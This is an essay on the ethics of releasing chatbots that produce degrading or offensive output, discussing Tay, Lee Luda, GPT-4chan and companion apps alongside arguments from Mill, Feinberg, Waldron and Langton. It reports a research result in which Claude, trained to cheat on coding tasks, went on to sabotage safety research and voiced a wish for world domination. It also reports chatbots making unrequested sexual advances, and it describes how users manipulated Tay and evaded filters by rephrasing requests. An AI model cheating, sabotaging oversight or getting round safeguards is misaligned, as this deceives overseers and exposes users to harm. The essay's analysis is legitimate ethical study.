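# Objectionable chatbot outputs: the ethical case for and against release, and the checks proposed beforehand

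## What people object to in chatbot outputs

A chatbot is a product that lets people talk to a language model, a program that developers train on large amounts of text and that generates text in reply. Almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI systems in February 2026, when more than a hundred independent experts published the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

Users have complained of slurs and unwanted sexual advances from chatbots, and researchers have recorded chatbots agreeing with bigots. Companies have taken chatbots offline within days or weeks of launch because of such outputs. People disagree about whether those companies were wrong to launch them and what checks should come before a launch. Part of that disagreement depends on how chatbots generate text.

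### Where the text comes from

A chatbot learns to reply from examples, and nobody writes its replies or the rules behind them in advance. During training, the model makes guesses, and an algorithm slightly changes the strength of its internal connections when a guess is wrong. In the first phase, pretraining, it guesses what comes next in documents such as news articles, code and quarrels on internet forums, so it can also learn to continue a quarrel.

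Early conversational models learned from sources such as Twitter, Reddit and film subtitles. In *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*, Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021) reviewed the evidence that models trained this way reproduce the derogatory associations in their data and can amplify them. (An E2E, or "end-to-end", system maps a user's message directly to a reply.) A model can therefore generate abuse that no employee wrote and that may not appear in any single training document.

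Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that a model learns to simulate a large cast of characters during pretraining, because predicting dialogue requires simulating the people in it. Developers then train the model further, encouraging helpful replies and discouraging harmful ones. On this theory, the further training picks out and refines one character, the Assistant, with whom the user then converses. The theory would explain an odd result described in Anthropic's shorter account for lay readers, *The persona selection model*. Researchers trained the company's model, Claude, to cheat on programming tasks, and it also began to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination, though nobody had trained it to do either. The suggested reason is that cheating is what a malicious character would do. Anthropic is confident that the theory captures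 something important about current chatbots, but less sure how much it leaves out.

A developer can also write content rules, which set out what the chatbot may, must or must not say, and judge replies against them during training. The deployer is whoever offers the model to users in a product, sometimes the developer and sometimes another firm. It can add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Filters are usually separate programs that inspect the user's message or the draft reply and block what looks bad, though the crudest only search for banned words.

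Developers can make objectionable outputs rarer but can't promise that there will be none. Dinan and colleagues cite experiments in which models trained on clean data still sometimes answered abusive users with flirtation or aggression. They also describe a 2020 comparison of several remedies, in which the most successful was a filter that examined both sides of the conversation and substituted a stock answer whenever either looked offensive. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, harmful text has become harder to extract, but users can still sometimes get it by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. Bergman, Abercrombie and colleagues (2022) point out in *Guiding the Release of Safer E2E Conversational AI through Value Sensitive Design* that the possible replies are too many, and too dependent on context, for anyone to explore exhaustively before release.

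### Three ways a reply can go wrong

Dinan and colleagues wrote for researchers deciding whether to release a conversational model they had built. They sort bad replies by what the chatbot does.

In the "instigator effect", the chatbot produces the offensive text itself. The main example is a tweet in which Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released in 2016, said it hated feminists and that they should burn in hell.

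In the "yea-sayer effect", a user writes something hateful and the chatbot goes along with it. When researchers told Zo, another Microsoft chatbot, that women exaggerate their problems at work, it replied "Heck women:(". This kind of agreement is hard to catch because a sentence like "I agree with you!" looks harmless without the message before it. Dinan and colleagues also name this effect after ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's early chatbot, which matched patterns in users' sentences and repeated their own phrases back to them.

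The "impostor effect" is unsafe advice in a dangerous situation. The example comes from a 2018 study by Bickmore and colleagues, in which a participant told Apple's voice assistant Siri about taking OxyContin, an opioid painkiller, for back pain, and asked how many drinks would be all right that evening. Siri set an alarm for ten o'clock, and the participant concluded that drinking until ten was fine. The researchers rated the potential harm as death. Siri was then much cruder than a present-day chatbot and had failed to parse the question, but the 2026 safety report still lists misleading advice among the things that current systems sometimes produce.

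These cases call for different kinds of judgement. Dinan and colleagues remark that whether a text is offensive can depend on who reads it. Their example is a chatbot that read out a news item containing the words "Santa Claus is definitely dead", which is a problem only if a small child is listening. Whether a chatbot should have agreed with something may depend on cultural norms. Bad advice in an emergency often does objectively measurable damage, such as physical injury.

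Whether people find a comment offensive can depend just as much on culture. *LLM-C3MOD* (2025), a paper on moderating hate speech across cultures, includes a Korean comment that equates the pop group Brave Girls with "feminist idol". The Korean dataset labels the comment offensive, though most foreigners would read it as neutral or as a compliment. To see why, a reader has to know that it appeared under a headline about a controversy in which "feminist" was an accusation. Critics had accused the convenience-store chain GS25 of hiding a feminist symbol in a poster's picture of a hand reaching for a sausage.

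Even within one language, whether a sentence is objectionable can depend on its context. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (Rauh, Mellor and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of someone who reports launching some experiments with a bug in them, then adds that they should all be killed. The speaker means the experiments, but the second sentence on its own reads as a call for murder.

### Offence, harm and the people involved

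Objectionable output is text that some users or bystanders find offensive or wrong. Harmful output is text that damages someone's interests, such as safety, health, reputation or equal standing. A racist insult aimed at the reader may well be both, but either can occur without the other. For example, Siri's answer about the alarm contained nothing rude but could have killed someone.

The opposite case is an adult who asks a companion chatbot for a love scene with an invented character and gets it. Many people would find the text distasteful, but it is hard to name anyone it harms, except perhaps the user. Bergman and colleagues raise the concern that a companion chatbot could replace human company and lead to unhealthy reliance. Many such users see the harm in filters rather than outputs. *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about romance with chatbots, found people who were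 angry about filters. One complained that they had had sex with an AI partner the month before but now could not even kiss her neck.

Harm can also build up across replies that nobody would object to individually. Rauh and colleagues note that the sentence "he was a doctor" is harmless on its own. But a model that makes doctors male more often than any other gender across thousands of conversations may still do harm, and nobody could detect this by reading a single conversation.

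It also matters whether the reader asked for the text, which the three effects don't cover. A person who asked for an obscene story has little reason to complain about receiving one, while someone who gets the same story unasked has much more. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) documents from app-store reviews that users of the companion app Replika have complained of sexual harassment by the chatbot since its release in 2017. Rauh and colleagues argue that a stereotype can also hurt the group it describes, even if none of its members reads the output.

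In November 2026, journalists at 404 Media found that Meta's Muse chatbot produced explicit roleplay and images resembling real women, reportedly even when the women tested it themselves, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta's New AI Chatbot Reportedly Sexts While Impersonating Real Women* (2026). A user who asks for such roleplay gets what they wanted, and no unwilling reader need be involved. The objection comes from the woman whose likeness the chatbot used, and the user's consent does not answer it.

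Rauh and colleagues add one more party, the apparent author. A chatbot that writes in the first person as a member of a group can misrepresent that group. Both early scandals involved chatbots that wrote as young women.

### Tay

Microsoft launched the chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. The company already had a Chinese chatbot, XiaoIce, with some 40 million users, and wanted to know whether something similar would work in a very different culture. Tay wrote like a teenage girl and was meant to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24 and to improve through conversation. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* quotes the promise on Tay's website: "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets."

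In *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues*, Rivas, Chelsi and colleagues (2020) reconstruct what happened with Tay. The software added new conversations to its database and trained on them. It also had a "repeat after me" function, which echoed a user's phrase and then kept it as vocabulary. Some users worked this out and fed it racist material on purpose. On the first evening Tay tweeted that humans were "super cool". About twelve hours later it tweeted that it hated everybody, and before noon that day it had endorsed Hitler. Within sixteen hours of launch it had tweeted more than 96,000 times, and Microsoft took it down. Rivas and colleagues do not separate the tweets that users dictated from those that the software composed, so it is hard to judge how much of the abuse was Tay's own.

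Microsoft apologised two days after the launch. In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), its head of research, Peter Lee, blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" but took full responsibility for failing to foresee it. Microsoft had built filters, run user studies and prepared for many kinds of abuse. But by Lee's account, the stress tests served "specifically to make interacting with Tay a positive experience", which is different from testing whether users could make it produce bigoted messages. Rivas and colleagues identify a narrower fault, the lack of a filter to decide whether a message was fit to learn from. On 30 March the team accidentally put Tay back online, and it repeatedly tweeted that its readers were too fast and should rest. Four years later, Microsoft had still not relaunched it.

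### Lee Luda

Scatter Lab, a start-up in Seoul, released the chatbot Lee Luda on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020. Lee Luda had the persona of a 20-year-old female student. It drew more than 750,000 users in three weeks, and The Korea Times (2021) reported that over 80 percent of them were teenagers.

Users soon began sharing screenshots. Luda had told one user that it "really hates" lesbians and had used a racial slur for Black people, according to The Next Web's *Chatbot shut down after saying it ‘really hates lesbians’* (2021). South China Morning Post's *South Korean firm suspends LGBT-hating chatbot over hate speech* reported that in another conversation it said it would "rather die" than live with a disability. Scatter Lab suspended the service on 12 January 2021.

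Luda's words had a different origin from Tay's. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* reports that the country's privacy regulator found Scatter Lab had trained the model on about 9.4 billion messages sent by 600,000 people through the messaging app KakaoTalk. The chatbot chose its replies from 100 million real messages by women in their twenties. If the system worked as the regulator described, a hateful reply was a message a real woman had once sent to someone, in a conversation the new reader could not see.

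The company had tried to prevent this. Its chief executive, Kim Jong-youn, told Chae (2021), in *Lee Lu-da 2.0*, that it had run a pilot with some 2,000 people for about six months and banned the biased and violent words it found. But 820,000 people then talked to Luda, and users found ways around the ban. Kim also said that users had written in after the suspension to say how much they missed Luda. One recalled that it had sent birthday wishes when the user's own parents had not. Kim had a motive to tell such stories because he was relaunching the product, but they are a reminder that not all users were there to provoke Luda.

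People whose chats had gone into the system objected too, since many did not know that an app for analysing their love life was passing their messages on. In April 2021 the regulator fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won (about $93,000) for eight breaches of privacy law in its handling of the messages, not for the hateful replies.

Luda returned in October 2022 with a model that generates new sentences instead of retrieving old ones, as Shin reports in *SK Telecom invests in chatbot start-up Scatter Lab*. This made it less likely to repeat a stranger's private message to a user word for word, but it also no longer had a finite stock of replies that someone could, in principle, review beforehand. Scatter Lab now counts about 2 million Luda users in total.

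### Three positions on release

Tay and Luda embarrassed companies that had wanted friendly chatbots. That description fits other cases less well, such as GPT-4chan, which its maker deliberately trained on posts from an abusive forum, and xAI's Grok, which posted antisemitic messages in 2025.

One view is that it is wrong to release a model that degrades people, even if some users want what it produces. Others hold that adults should get the text they ask for, and that other people's distaste is no reason to withhold it. A third view is that the limits should depend on the user and the setting, so a chatbot might write for an adult novelist what it would refuse to write for a child.

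## The case against releasing a model that degrades people

Some objections to releasing an abusive chatbot depend on what happens afterward, such as a campaign of harassment. A stronger objection is that the release is wrong in itself, even if nobody can point to a later injury. People argued over this in June 2022, when a machine learning researcher released what he called "the most horrible model on the internet".

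### GPT-4chan

Yannic Kilcher, who makes YouTube videos explaining AI research, took the freely available language model GPT-J and trained it further on posts from /pol/, the "Politically Incorrect" board of the anonymous forum 4chan. Many users there write racist, antisemitic and misogynist posts. *Raiders of the Lost Kek* (Papasavva, Zannettou and colleagues, 2020) had published the /pol/ posts for researchers who study 4chan, in a dataset of 3.3 million threads and 134.5 million posts from June 2016 to November 2019.

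Kilcher then let the model post on /pol/ without saying it was a bot. According to *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’* (Mellor, 2022), ten bots posted 30,000 times over two 24-hour periods. About 15,000 posts came in a single day, which Kilcher put at more than a tenth of the board's traffic. The Next Web's *AI chatbot trained on 4chan pol automates bigotry at scale* gives a consistent figure of roughly 150,000 posts a day for the board.

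Users noticed the volume of posts and started threads to work out who was responsible. Some suspected a government agent, others a whole team. Empty posts revealed that the accounts were bots. The model had learned from users who posted a picture with no text, but the bots couldn't attach pictures. After Kilcher withdrew the bots, users went on accusing each other of being bots.

On 3 June Kilcher published a video about the project and put the trained model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, where anyone could download it. Visitors could also try it online, under the warning "This thing is vile", quoted in Boing Boing's *AI text generator trained on 4chan* (2022). An account by the AI researcher Andrey Kurenkov in The Gradient (2022) reproduces part of the model card, the page that documents the model. Kilcher wrote there that offensive outputs were "very likely", and strongly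 recommended that nobody deploy the model in the real world without understanding its behaviour and setting strict limits. The Algorithmic Bridge reports that he said in the video that the model "isn't ready to be deployed anywhere", although he had already deployed it himself.

Hugging Face changed its position several times. Kilcher contacted the staff a few weeks before the release, and they did not ask him to wait. When users complained in KCramer's thread *Decision to Post*, the chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the posting experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate". He kept the model up, with its on-page demo disabled, because Kilcher had labelled it clearly and researchers might learn from it. The staff then rushed out a feature that restricted access, and soon afterwards removed access altogether. In ykilcher's thread *Conditions for availability*, they said they would block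 the model indefinitely because they could find no licence or gate that would limit it to research. People had downloaded it more than 1,400 times, and some had posted copies elsewhere.

In Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022), Kilcher said that he was a YouTuber, not an academic, and that the project was "a prank and light-hearted trolling". He said his bots were milder than most of what people read on 4chan, and that he had limited their posts and kept their code to himself. He repeatedly asked critics to name one concrete harm from GPT-4chan that nobody could have caused with GPT-2, GPT-J or a list of swear words.

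Kilcher also claimed a scientific result. GPT-4chan scored slightly higher than GPT-J and GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions. Kurenkov pointed out that all three did worse than chance on the multiple-choice version, so any training that made a model's answers more random would have raised its score. Vee (2022) was more generous in *Automated Trolling*, arguing that a test of truthfulness is poor if so toxic a model can do well on it, and that Kilcher made a legitimate contribution by exposing this. But he could have shown it without making the 30,000 posts.

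On 21 June, Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University circulated a statement titled "Condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan". By 5 July it had 360 signatories, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, as well as Papasavva and Zannettou, who had helped compile the dataset. Liang and Reich noted that the board had been linked to white-supremacist violence such as the previous month's shooting in Buffalo, and accused Kilcher of posting deceptively. They allowed that someone might reasonably train a model on toxic text, for example to detect such text online, but they could find no reasonable ground for deploying GPT-4chan.

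### People who had not agreed

Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher, argued that Kilcher had experimented on people without their consent. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. It is wrong to expose people to degrading text as part of an experiment unless they have agreed to take part.
2. The users of /pol/, many of them teenagers by Oakden-Rayner's account, did not know about the experiment and so could not agree.
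3. Kilcher therefore wronged them by running it.

Kilcher's reply that he was not an academic is weak. It explains why no ethics board had to approve the project, but his obligations to the people reading his bots' posts did not depend on his employer. His other reply, that users of /pol/ expect both bots and abuse, is better, since anyone who opens the board has chosen to read abuse. But he still wronged these users, mainly by deceiving them. They had not chosen to be test subjects, and the threads they started about the mystery poster suggest that they cared who was writing.

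The argument does not apply to a person who privately asks what they know is a chatbot for something vile, but it does apply to someone who asks for something else. Kathryn Cramer, a graduate student, tried GPT-4chan's demo four times with harmless tweets as prompts. One reply included a post that was just a racial slur, and another turned a sentence about climate change into a conspiracy theory about Jews. A clear warning beforehand would weaken such a user's complaint. But a user cannot consent on behalf of the people the text insults, so any claim that it wrongs them needs a different argument.

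### A result the developer foresaw

Os Keyes, a doctoral candidate at the University of Washington, thought that Kilcher's demand for proof of harm missed the point. If someone threw gas-station cards over a prison wall, Keyes told Vice, nobody should have to wait for the first parolee to start a fire before calling it stupid. The reasoning is roughly this:

1. It is wrong to give everyone a tool that you expect some people to use to hurt others, unless the benefits justify the risk and you have no safer way to get them.
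2. Kilcher expected the model to produce hate speech and warned against deploying it.
3. He had a safer way, which was to give the model only to researchers who asked for it, as he did with the logs of his bots' conversations.
4. So he was wrong to release it to everyone.

His warnings count in his favour, but they also support the second premise. Microsoft could at least say it had not foreseen what users would do to Tay.

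Kilcher's best answer is that the release made little difference, since GPT-J and the dataset were already public. Kurenkov replied, correctly, that a ready-made model saves a would-be harasser work, but nobody measured how much. Blocking one model also did not keep others from appearing. v2ray's *GPT4chan-8B*, also trained on 4chan posts, was later available on Hugging Face itself. A reader of The Algorithmic Bridge argued that whoever misuses a model bears sole responsibility, because sharing one is only telling other people how to use mathematics, but that reasoning would also clear the person who threw the cards of any blame.

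A more serious difficulty is that every developer foresees some degrading text, so if that were enough to make a release wrong, it would be wrong to release any chatbot. The argument therefore has to depend on how often the text appears and what the developer gains by accepting it. GPT-4chan does badly on both measures, because abuse was its normal output. Even so, the argument rests on expected harm, so it can establish that Kilcher was reckless but not that the release would have been wrong however things turned out.

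### From an insult to an environment

Arthur Holland Michel, an AI researcher who has written for the International Committee of the Red Cross, conceded to Vice that human trolls already did what the bots did. What worried Michel was the volume. One person had made 30,000 posts in a few days, and a coordinated team of a hundred could make far more. The argument from scale goes:

1. People can ignore or answer an occasional insult, but a constant stream of insults changes what a place is like for those it targets.
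2. A model lets one person produce such a stream cheaply.
3. Whoever releases the model to everyone therefore gives each of them the means to spoil places that other people share.

Vee adds that people have to go looking for the language of /pol/, which is objectionable by design, whereas anyone with the model can produce the same language elsewhere. This seems to me the stronger half of the argument, because the bots didn't change /pol/ itself much. Roman Ring, an engineer at DeepMind, was guessing when he called it "not impossible" that the bots had pushed somebody over the edge.

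There are also practical limits to flooding a forum. Kilcher pointed out that most websites require a login, that 4chan had blocked him, and that GPT-4chan was too erratic for targeted campaigns. Anyone who wants to flood a forum has to get past its defences whichever model they use. The argument from scale is therefore a good argument against flooding forums, but it counts against releasing a model only if people who wanted to flood them lacked enough text. They probably didn't, because GPT-J was freely available. The argument is also weaker for private chats, because a million separate conversations don't take place in a space that readers share.

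### Equal standing

Waldron, in *Dignity and Defamation*, the 2009 lectures behind his book *The Harm in Hate Speech*, defends laws against hate speech without relying on hurt feelings. Jeremy Waldron is a legal philosopher, and he separates offence from attacks on dignity. According to the summary in NYU Law's *The Harm in Hate Speech*, he would leave a newspaper free to offend believers with a cartoon of a religious leader as a terrorist. An attack on dignity denies that the members of a group are equal members of society. Applied to a model, his argument would be:

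1. Everyone is entitled to the assurance that they can go about their lives without facing abuse, discrimination or violence because of their race, religion or sex.
2. Public and lasting expressions of contempt for a group weaken that assurance, whether or not a given reader is upset.
3. A person who releases a model built to imitate such expressions adds to them.
4. The release therefore wrongs the members of the group.

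Waldron thinks hate speech laws aim mainly to reduce the visible presence of hatred, and he does not try to prove that they reduce violence or reform bigots. If he is right, Kilcher's demand for a later injury overlooks a wrong, because the targets lose some of their assurance as soon as the text is posted. Waldron also has to answer the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who argued that a state that bans hate speech may undermine the legitimacy of its other laws. That objection does not apply to a developer who chooses not to release a model.

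The third premise is the weak one. Waldron is mostly concerned with what people print, post or paste up, and the review of *The Harm in Hate Speech* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes his description of hate speech as "actions performed in public". A chat that only one person reads is closer to private talk. A downloaded model adds nothing to the public environment until someone posts what it produces. Even 4chan posts are an imperfect fit for Waldron's concern, since the site permanently deletes them.

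This argument applies best to the bots' posts, and passing them off as human made things worse. A Jewish reader who thought people had written 15,000 such posts in a day would have overestimated how many people despised Jews. Labeling the posts as bot-written would have prevented that mistake, but their wording would have been the same.

### Speech that subordinates

The philosopher Rae Langton gives a reason to think that speech can degrade people apart from its effects. Her 1993 paper on pornography, *Speech Acts and Unspeakable Acts*, draws on J. L. Austin's distinction between what a speaker says, what the speaker does in saying it, and what happens as a result. MIT OpenCourseWare's notes on the paper use the example of a "Whites only" sign. The sign may cause black people to stay away, but whoever puts it up, with the power to enforce it, has already ranked them as inferior, permitted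 others to discriminate against them and taken away their right to enter.

Langton argues that pornography may subordinate women in the same way. She also argues that it can silence them. As Philosop-her (2014) puts the view, a woman's "no" may fail as a refusal when the hearer has absorbed the myth that women "ask for it". A version for chatbots would run:

1. Speech subordinates a group if it ranks the members as inferior, permits others to mistreat them or deprives them of powers.
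2. Some chatbot outputs do this.
3. Subordinating people is wrong whatever happens next.
4. So it is wrong to release a chatbot that is known to produce such outputs.

The second premise faces the authority problem. Only an umpire can make a serve a fault by calling it one, and an anonymous bot on /pol/ looks much more like a spectator. Langton replies in *The Authority of Hate Speech* that speakers can gain authority informally, when hearers go along with what the speakers take for granted. Cousens (2023), in *Solving the Authority Problem*, appeals instead to a thinner kind of authority, which comes from a speaker's standing in an "activity of oppression" with its own norms. *Be What I Say* doubts that even pornographers have authority, because no accepted conventions entitle them to issue rulings.

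Users on /pol/ suspected the bots of being government agents, but accounts of the episode do not describe anyone objecting to the bots' bigotry, which gives Langton's reply some support. However, many of those users already held the same views, so the bots can hardly have given them much new permission. A general-purpose assistant that people trust for facts might have more authority than GPT-4chan did. Langton holds that being believed can be a basis for being obeyed, so her argument may be stronger against a respected chatbot that politely ranks one group below another.

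The first part of the University of Belgrade Faculty of Law's *Should We Be Offended by AI Slurs?* argues that an insult needs a speaker who means it and understands it, so a model can only mimic one. The second part replies that impact matters more than intent. That may be true, but Langton was trying to make the argument without appealing to effects. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, take a middle position and call chatbots "proto-assertors". Langton's own theory is fairly flexible about intention, since it allows that someone who intends only to advise can end up giving an order because of who they are.

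Holdier and Weirich, in *AI Romance and Misogyny*, avoid the problem by attributing the chatbot's message to its designers' choices. A transport authority gives drivers orders through a traffic light, even though the light itself can't speak. Similarly, they argue, an app that lets users set an AI girlfriend's personality on a scale from "shy" to "flirty" conveys that controlling a partner is possible and desirable, even if the designers never meant to send that message.

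The repaired argument works best when the degradation is part of the design. Kilcher chose /pol/ and set out to imitate it. If a developer trains a model to avoid slurs and it still produces one, the slur is much harder to read as a message built into the product. The argument therefore applies to GPT-4chan but not to every model that sometimes degrades people.

Corvi, Washington and colleagues at Microsoft take a broader view of harm in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025). They classify "Obviously bisexuals are messed up" as demeaning because it disempowers a group by marking its members as deviant. On their account, a system further entrenches a harmful hierarchy as soon as it generates such a portrayal. That is hard to accept when the sentence appears in a private window and its only reader dismisses it.

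### Views that nobody examined

Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues objected to ordinary large models a year before GPT-4chan, in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). Their argument can be put like this:

1. Developers train models on more internet text than anyone can examine.
2. Dominant groups' views, including their prejudices, are over-represented in that text.
3. A model reproduces those views without understanding them.
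4. Developers who release such a model therefore spread prejudices that they have never looked at.

Examining training data doesn't prevent abusive output when the developer wants it. This makes GPT-4chan an odd example of why developers should examine their data, because Kilcher knew exactly what was in his. Papasavva and colleagues had documented it and given the posts toxicity scores.

Bad data does not always lead to a bad model. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on different mixtures of clean and toxic text. The models trained on more toxic text produced more of it at first, but the researchers could then remove the toxicity more easily and with less damage to the models' general abilities. Training data is therefore a poor guide to whether releasing a model is wrong. Bender and colleagues' argument is better taken as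 a reason to examine both the data and the finished model before anyone uses it.

### The model, the posting and the download

Few of the critics objected to the existence of GPT-4chan. Oakden-Rayner wrote that there was "nothing wrong" with making a model from 4chan posts and testing it, and Liang and Reich allowed for such research in their statement. The undisclosed posting is much harder to defend, since it deceived people and put the abuse in public. In The Gradient, Kurenkov judged Kilcher's actions harmful and unethical "to some extent", though not grossly so.

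The open download is harder to judge, because researchers do use machine-written hate speech to train programs that detect hate speech written by people. Users of one such dataset, ToxiGen, are asked to fill in a form first. Oakden-Rayner proposed the system that medical researchers use for sensitive data, in which applicants describe their project and sign an agreement. Kilcher later said he would accept registration. Hugging Face had no such feature ready when he released the model, but he could have waited, or sent the model to researchers who emailed him.

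Hugging Face justified the permanent block on the grounds that no gate could ensure the model was used only for research, but medical databases would also struggle to meet that standard. The arguments against the download support restricting access more clearly than they support a ban.

Some people who opposed the release also disliked the statement against it. Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* reports that Dustin Tran, a researcher at Google Brain, opposed the unrestricted deployment of GPT-4chan but thought a letter condemning one independent researcher seemed like "unnecessary pitchfork behaviour". He wanted something more civil and actionable. His complaint is about how Kilcher was treated and doesn't answer the objections to the release, but it has some force because many of the signatories worked at powerful institutions and Kilcher had acted alone.

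Vee doubted that any "AI community" had the standing to set rules for everyone who uses free tools, and asked whether the dataset's compilers and Hugging Face deserved censure too. Liang and Reich had conceded that the field lacked shared norms, and a proposal for a review board was only a month old, but they held that researchers still had to speak out against plainly irresponsible conduct. Doing so carried personal risk. After criticising Kilcher, Oakden-Rayner received a wave of transphobic abuse, which Kilcher condemned.

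## The case for letting adults get what they ask for

Several of Kilcher's critics would have let a willing researcher have a copy of GPT-4chan. People with a permissive view of chatbots go further and would let any adult who wants a cruel joke or an obscene story have one, however much it disgusts others.

Part of the case rests on users' rights. John Coleman, legislative counsel at the American free-speech group FIRE, calls AI "an expressive tool" and says its users keep their right to share and seek information. He was talking about US constitutional law, but the moral argument doesn't depend on it.

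Calvet-Bademunt (2024), in *Generative AI Developers Should Commit to Free Speech and Access to Information*, warns that a handful of AI providers could shape what millions of people read and write. Google's Gemini might, for example, help Gmail users draft messages in favour of one view but refuse to help with another. Such a refusal would affect people while they are still writing, whereas a publisher who turns down a book leaves the author free to write it.

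People can distrust regulators without concluding that adults should get whatever they ask for. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence is Best Left to Researchers*, a libertarian article about OpenAI's 2019 decision to withhold its GPT-2 model, argued that policymakers were too slow and knew too little to judge such releases. It still argued that researchers should be selective about who got access, even though withholding a model would only slightly raise the cost of building another.

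### Mill's harm principle

The permissive view comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Pomona College's *Feinberg on Offense Notes for April 5* summarise Mill's harm principle: the state may interfere with someone's liberty only when necessary "to prevent harm to others". Neither the person's own good nor the neighbours' disapproval is a sufficient reason. Mill uses "others" to mean adults of sound mind who have not consented. Dangerous conduct counts as harmful even when nobody gets hurt, so the principle doesn't protect a drunk driver who gets home safely.

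Mill thought opinions deserved very wide protection, but not in every setting. He wrote that a newspaper may print the claim that corn dealers starve the poor, but the state may punish someone who says the same thing to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house.

Usually a company withholds a chatbot's text, and a company has no power to fine or imprison anyone. The Jack Miller Center's *Freedom of Speech Resources* points out that Mill also opposed the suppression of speech by society and within private institutions. But a company that declines to write a joke is not forcing anyone to do anything, and its staff have liberties too. Mill's principle supports leaving a willing developer free to serve a willing adult. Showing that developers ought to be willing requires a further argument, such as Calvet-Bademunt's worry about a few powerful firms.

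### Feinberg's test for offence

Some conduct harms nobody, yet almost everyone would want it stopped. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg illustrated this with stories about a bus passenger on her way to an important appointment while the people around her eat vomit, mutilate a corpse or have sex with an animal. In *Offense to Others*, part of *The Moral Limits of the Criminal Law*, Feinberg (1988) concluded that preventing serious offence is always a relevant reason for a legal prohibition, though other reasons may outweigh it.

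In *Regulating Offense, Nurturing Offense*, Simpson (2018) explains how Feinberg could believe this and remain a liberal. Feinberg compares offence to a foul smell or a neighbour's noise. Offence need not damage any of the passenger's interests, but it limits her freedom by taking her attention away from her own business.

Almost anything offends someone, so Feinberg weighs the offence against the conduct that causes it. Offence is more serious when it is intense, lasts a long time and would be felt by many people. It is less serious when people can easily avoid it, and it counts for very little when they chose to expose themselves to it. He weighs this against the conduct's importance to the person engaged in it and its value to society. He also considers whether the person could have done it elsewhere or less offensively, whether they acted from spite, and whether such conduct is usual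 in that place. He gives expression special protection, so the offensiveness of an opinion is never enough to justify banning it, though the way someone forces it on other people may be.

Feinberg's considerations apply naturally to chatbots, although he was writing about criminal law and a company may reasonably withhold material that no court should punish.

Suppose a man privately asks a chatbot for a racist joke and gets one. He is the only reader, he chose to read it, and he could have avoided it by not asking. Members of the group it mocks never see it. Simpson quotes the philosopher Douglas Husak's remark that people can be harmed without knowing it but cannot be offended without feeling it. Members of the group might still be appalled to learn that the chatbot tells such jokes. Feinberg called offence at the mere thought of something "profound offence" and admitted that the comparison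 with nuisances explains it poorly. But he would not let it justify banning discreet private conduct, because such a ban would give everyone a veto over everyone else's private life. The joke has little value, but Feinberg would protect it because there is also little to weigh against it. This does not answer Waldron's complaint about equal standing, which does not depend on anyone taking offence.

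Suppose a companion chatbot makes a sexual advance that its user did not ask for, as Replika users have complained. She can close the app, which makes her better off than the passenger on the bus. But she had no warning, and leaving for good means giving up a companion she may have confided in for months. Whether she consented depends on what the deployer offered her. She accepted some flirtation if she switched on a romance setting, but not if she wanted a friend to talk to about her day. Almost nothing counts in favour of the advance, because no person is expressing a desire or an opinion and the deployer could have made the chatbot ask first. Feinberg would not protect it, and this is clearest if the chatbot continues after she has told it to stop.

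One of Simpson's examples makes it harder to judge how serious this offence is. A woman who unexpectedly sees a man's genitals will be far more troubled if he exposed himself to her on purpose than if his clothing slipped on a sports field. A chatbot's advance may seem closer to the accident, since nobody is leering at her, but somebody did choose it if the deployer tuned the chatbot to flirt with everyone.

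An automated account that posts a slur on a public network is even harder to defend. Many people see the slur without asking to, and have read it before they can block the account. Feinberg's protection for opinions would help a person who used the word to make a point, but it is unclear whose opinion the account expresses. Index on Censorship's *The ethics of AI-generated content and who (or what) is responsible* (2025) reports that in July 2025 Poland's digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, said of Grok that freedom of speech "belongs to humans, not to artificial intelligence". That answer fails when the account's owner set out to produce such posts, as Kilcher did, because the speech is then partly the owner's. Feinberg would still ask whether the owner acted from spite, whether the owner could have made the point another way, and where the post appeared. Readers of /pol/ expect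 slurs, so the post would be less offensive there than on an ordinary network, where Feinberg would probably not protect it.

The joke and the post might contain the same word. Under Feinberg's test, the main difference between them is whether the reader asked for it, which is why people with permissive views like the test.

Simpson thinks Feinberg allows too much regulation. He accepts that offence can limit people's freedom, but conjectures that laws against it encourage people to take offence more readily. If that is right, a company that withdraws every output people complain about should expect more complaints. The argument has some force for outputs that insult somebody's beliefs, but much less against a rule that chatbots should not proposition people, because people dislike being propositioned even without a rule against it.

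### Competition instead of regulation

Chatbots that give adults what they ask for will also produce bigotry and falsehoods that nobody wanted. In *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (2024), Jiawei Zhang, a legal scholar at the Technical University of Munich, argues that competition can correct much of this better than regulation can. Zhang means competition among chatbots, and between chatbots and search engines, newspapers, television and every other source of information.

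The argument about rival chatbots depends on how easily users can switch. Unlike a social network, a chatbot doesn't become more useful when a user's friends join, so a dissatisfied user can move to another with little trouble or use several at once. Users can also compare two chatbots' answers more easily than two rankings of search results. A company whose chatbot is bigoted or unreliable should therefore lose customers. Zhang points out that companies had added warnings, invited feedback and published accounts of their models' risks without pressure from regulators. The top-ranked chatbot also changed on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on competing answers. Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in March 2024, and a Gemini model was in first place by mid-November.

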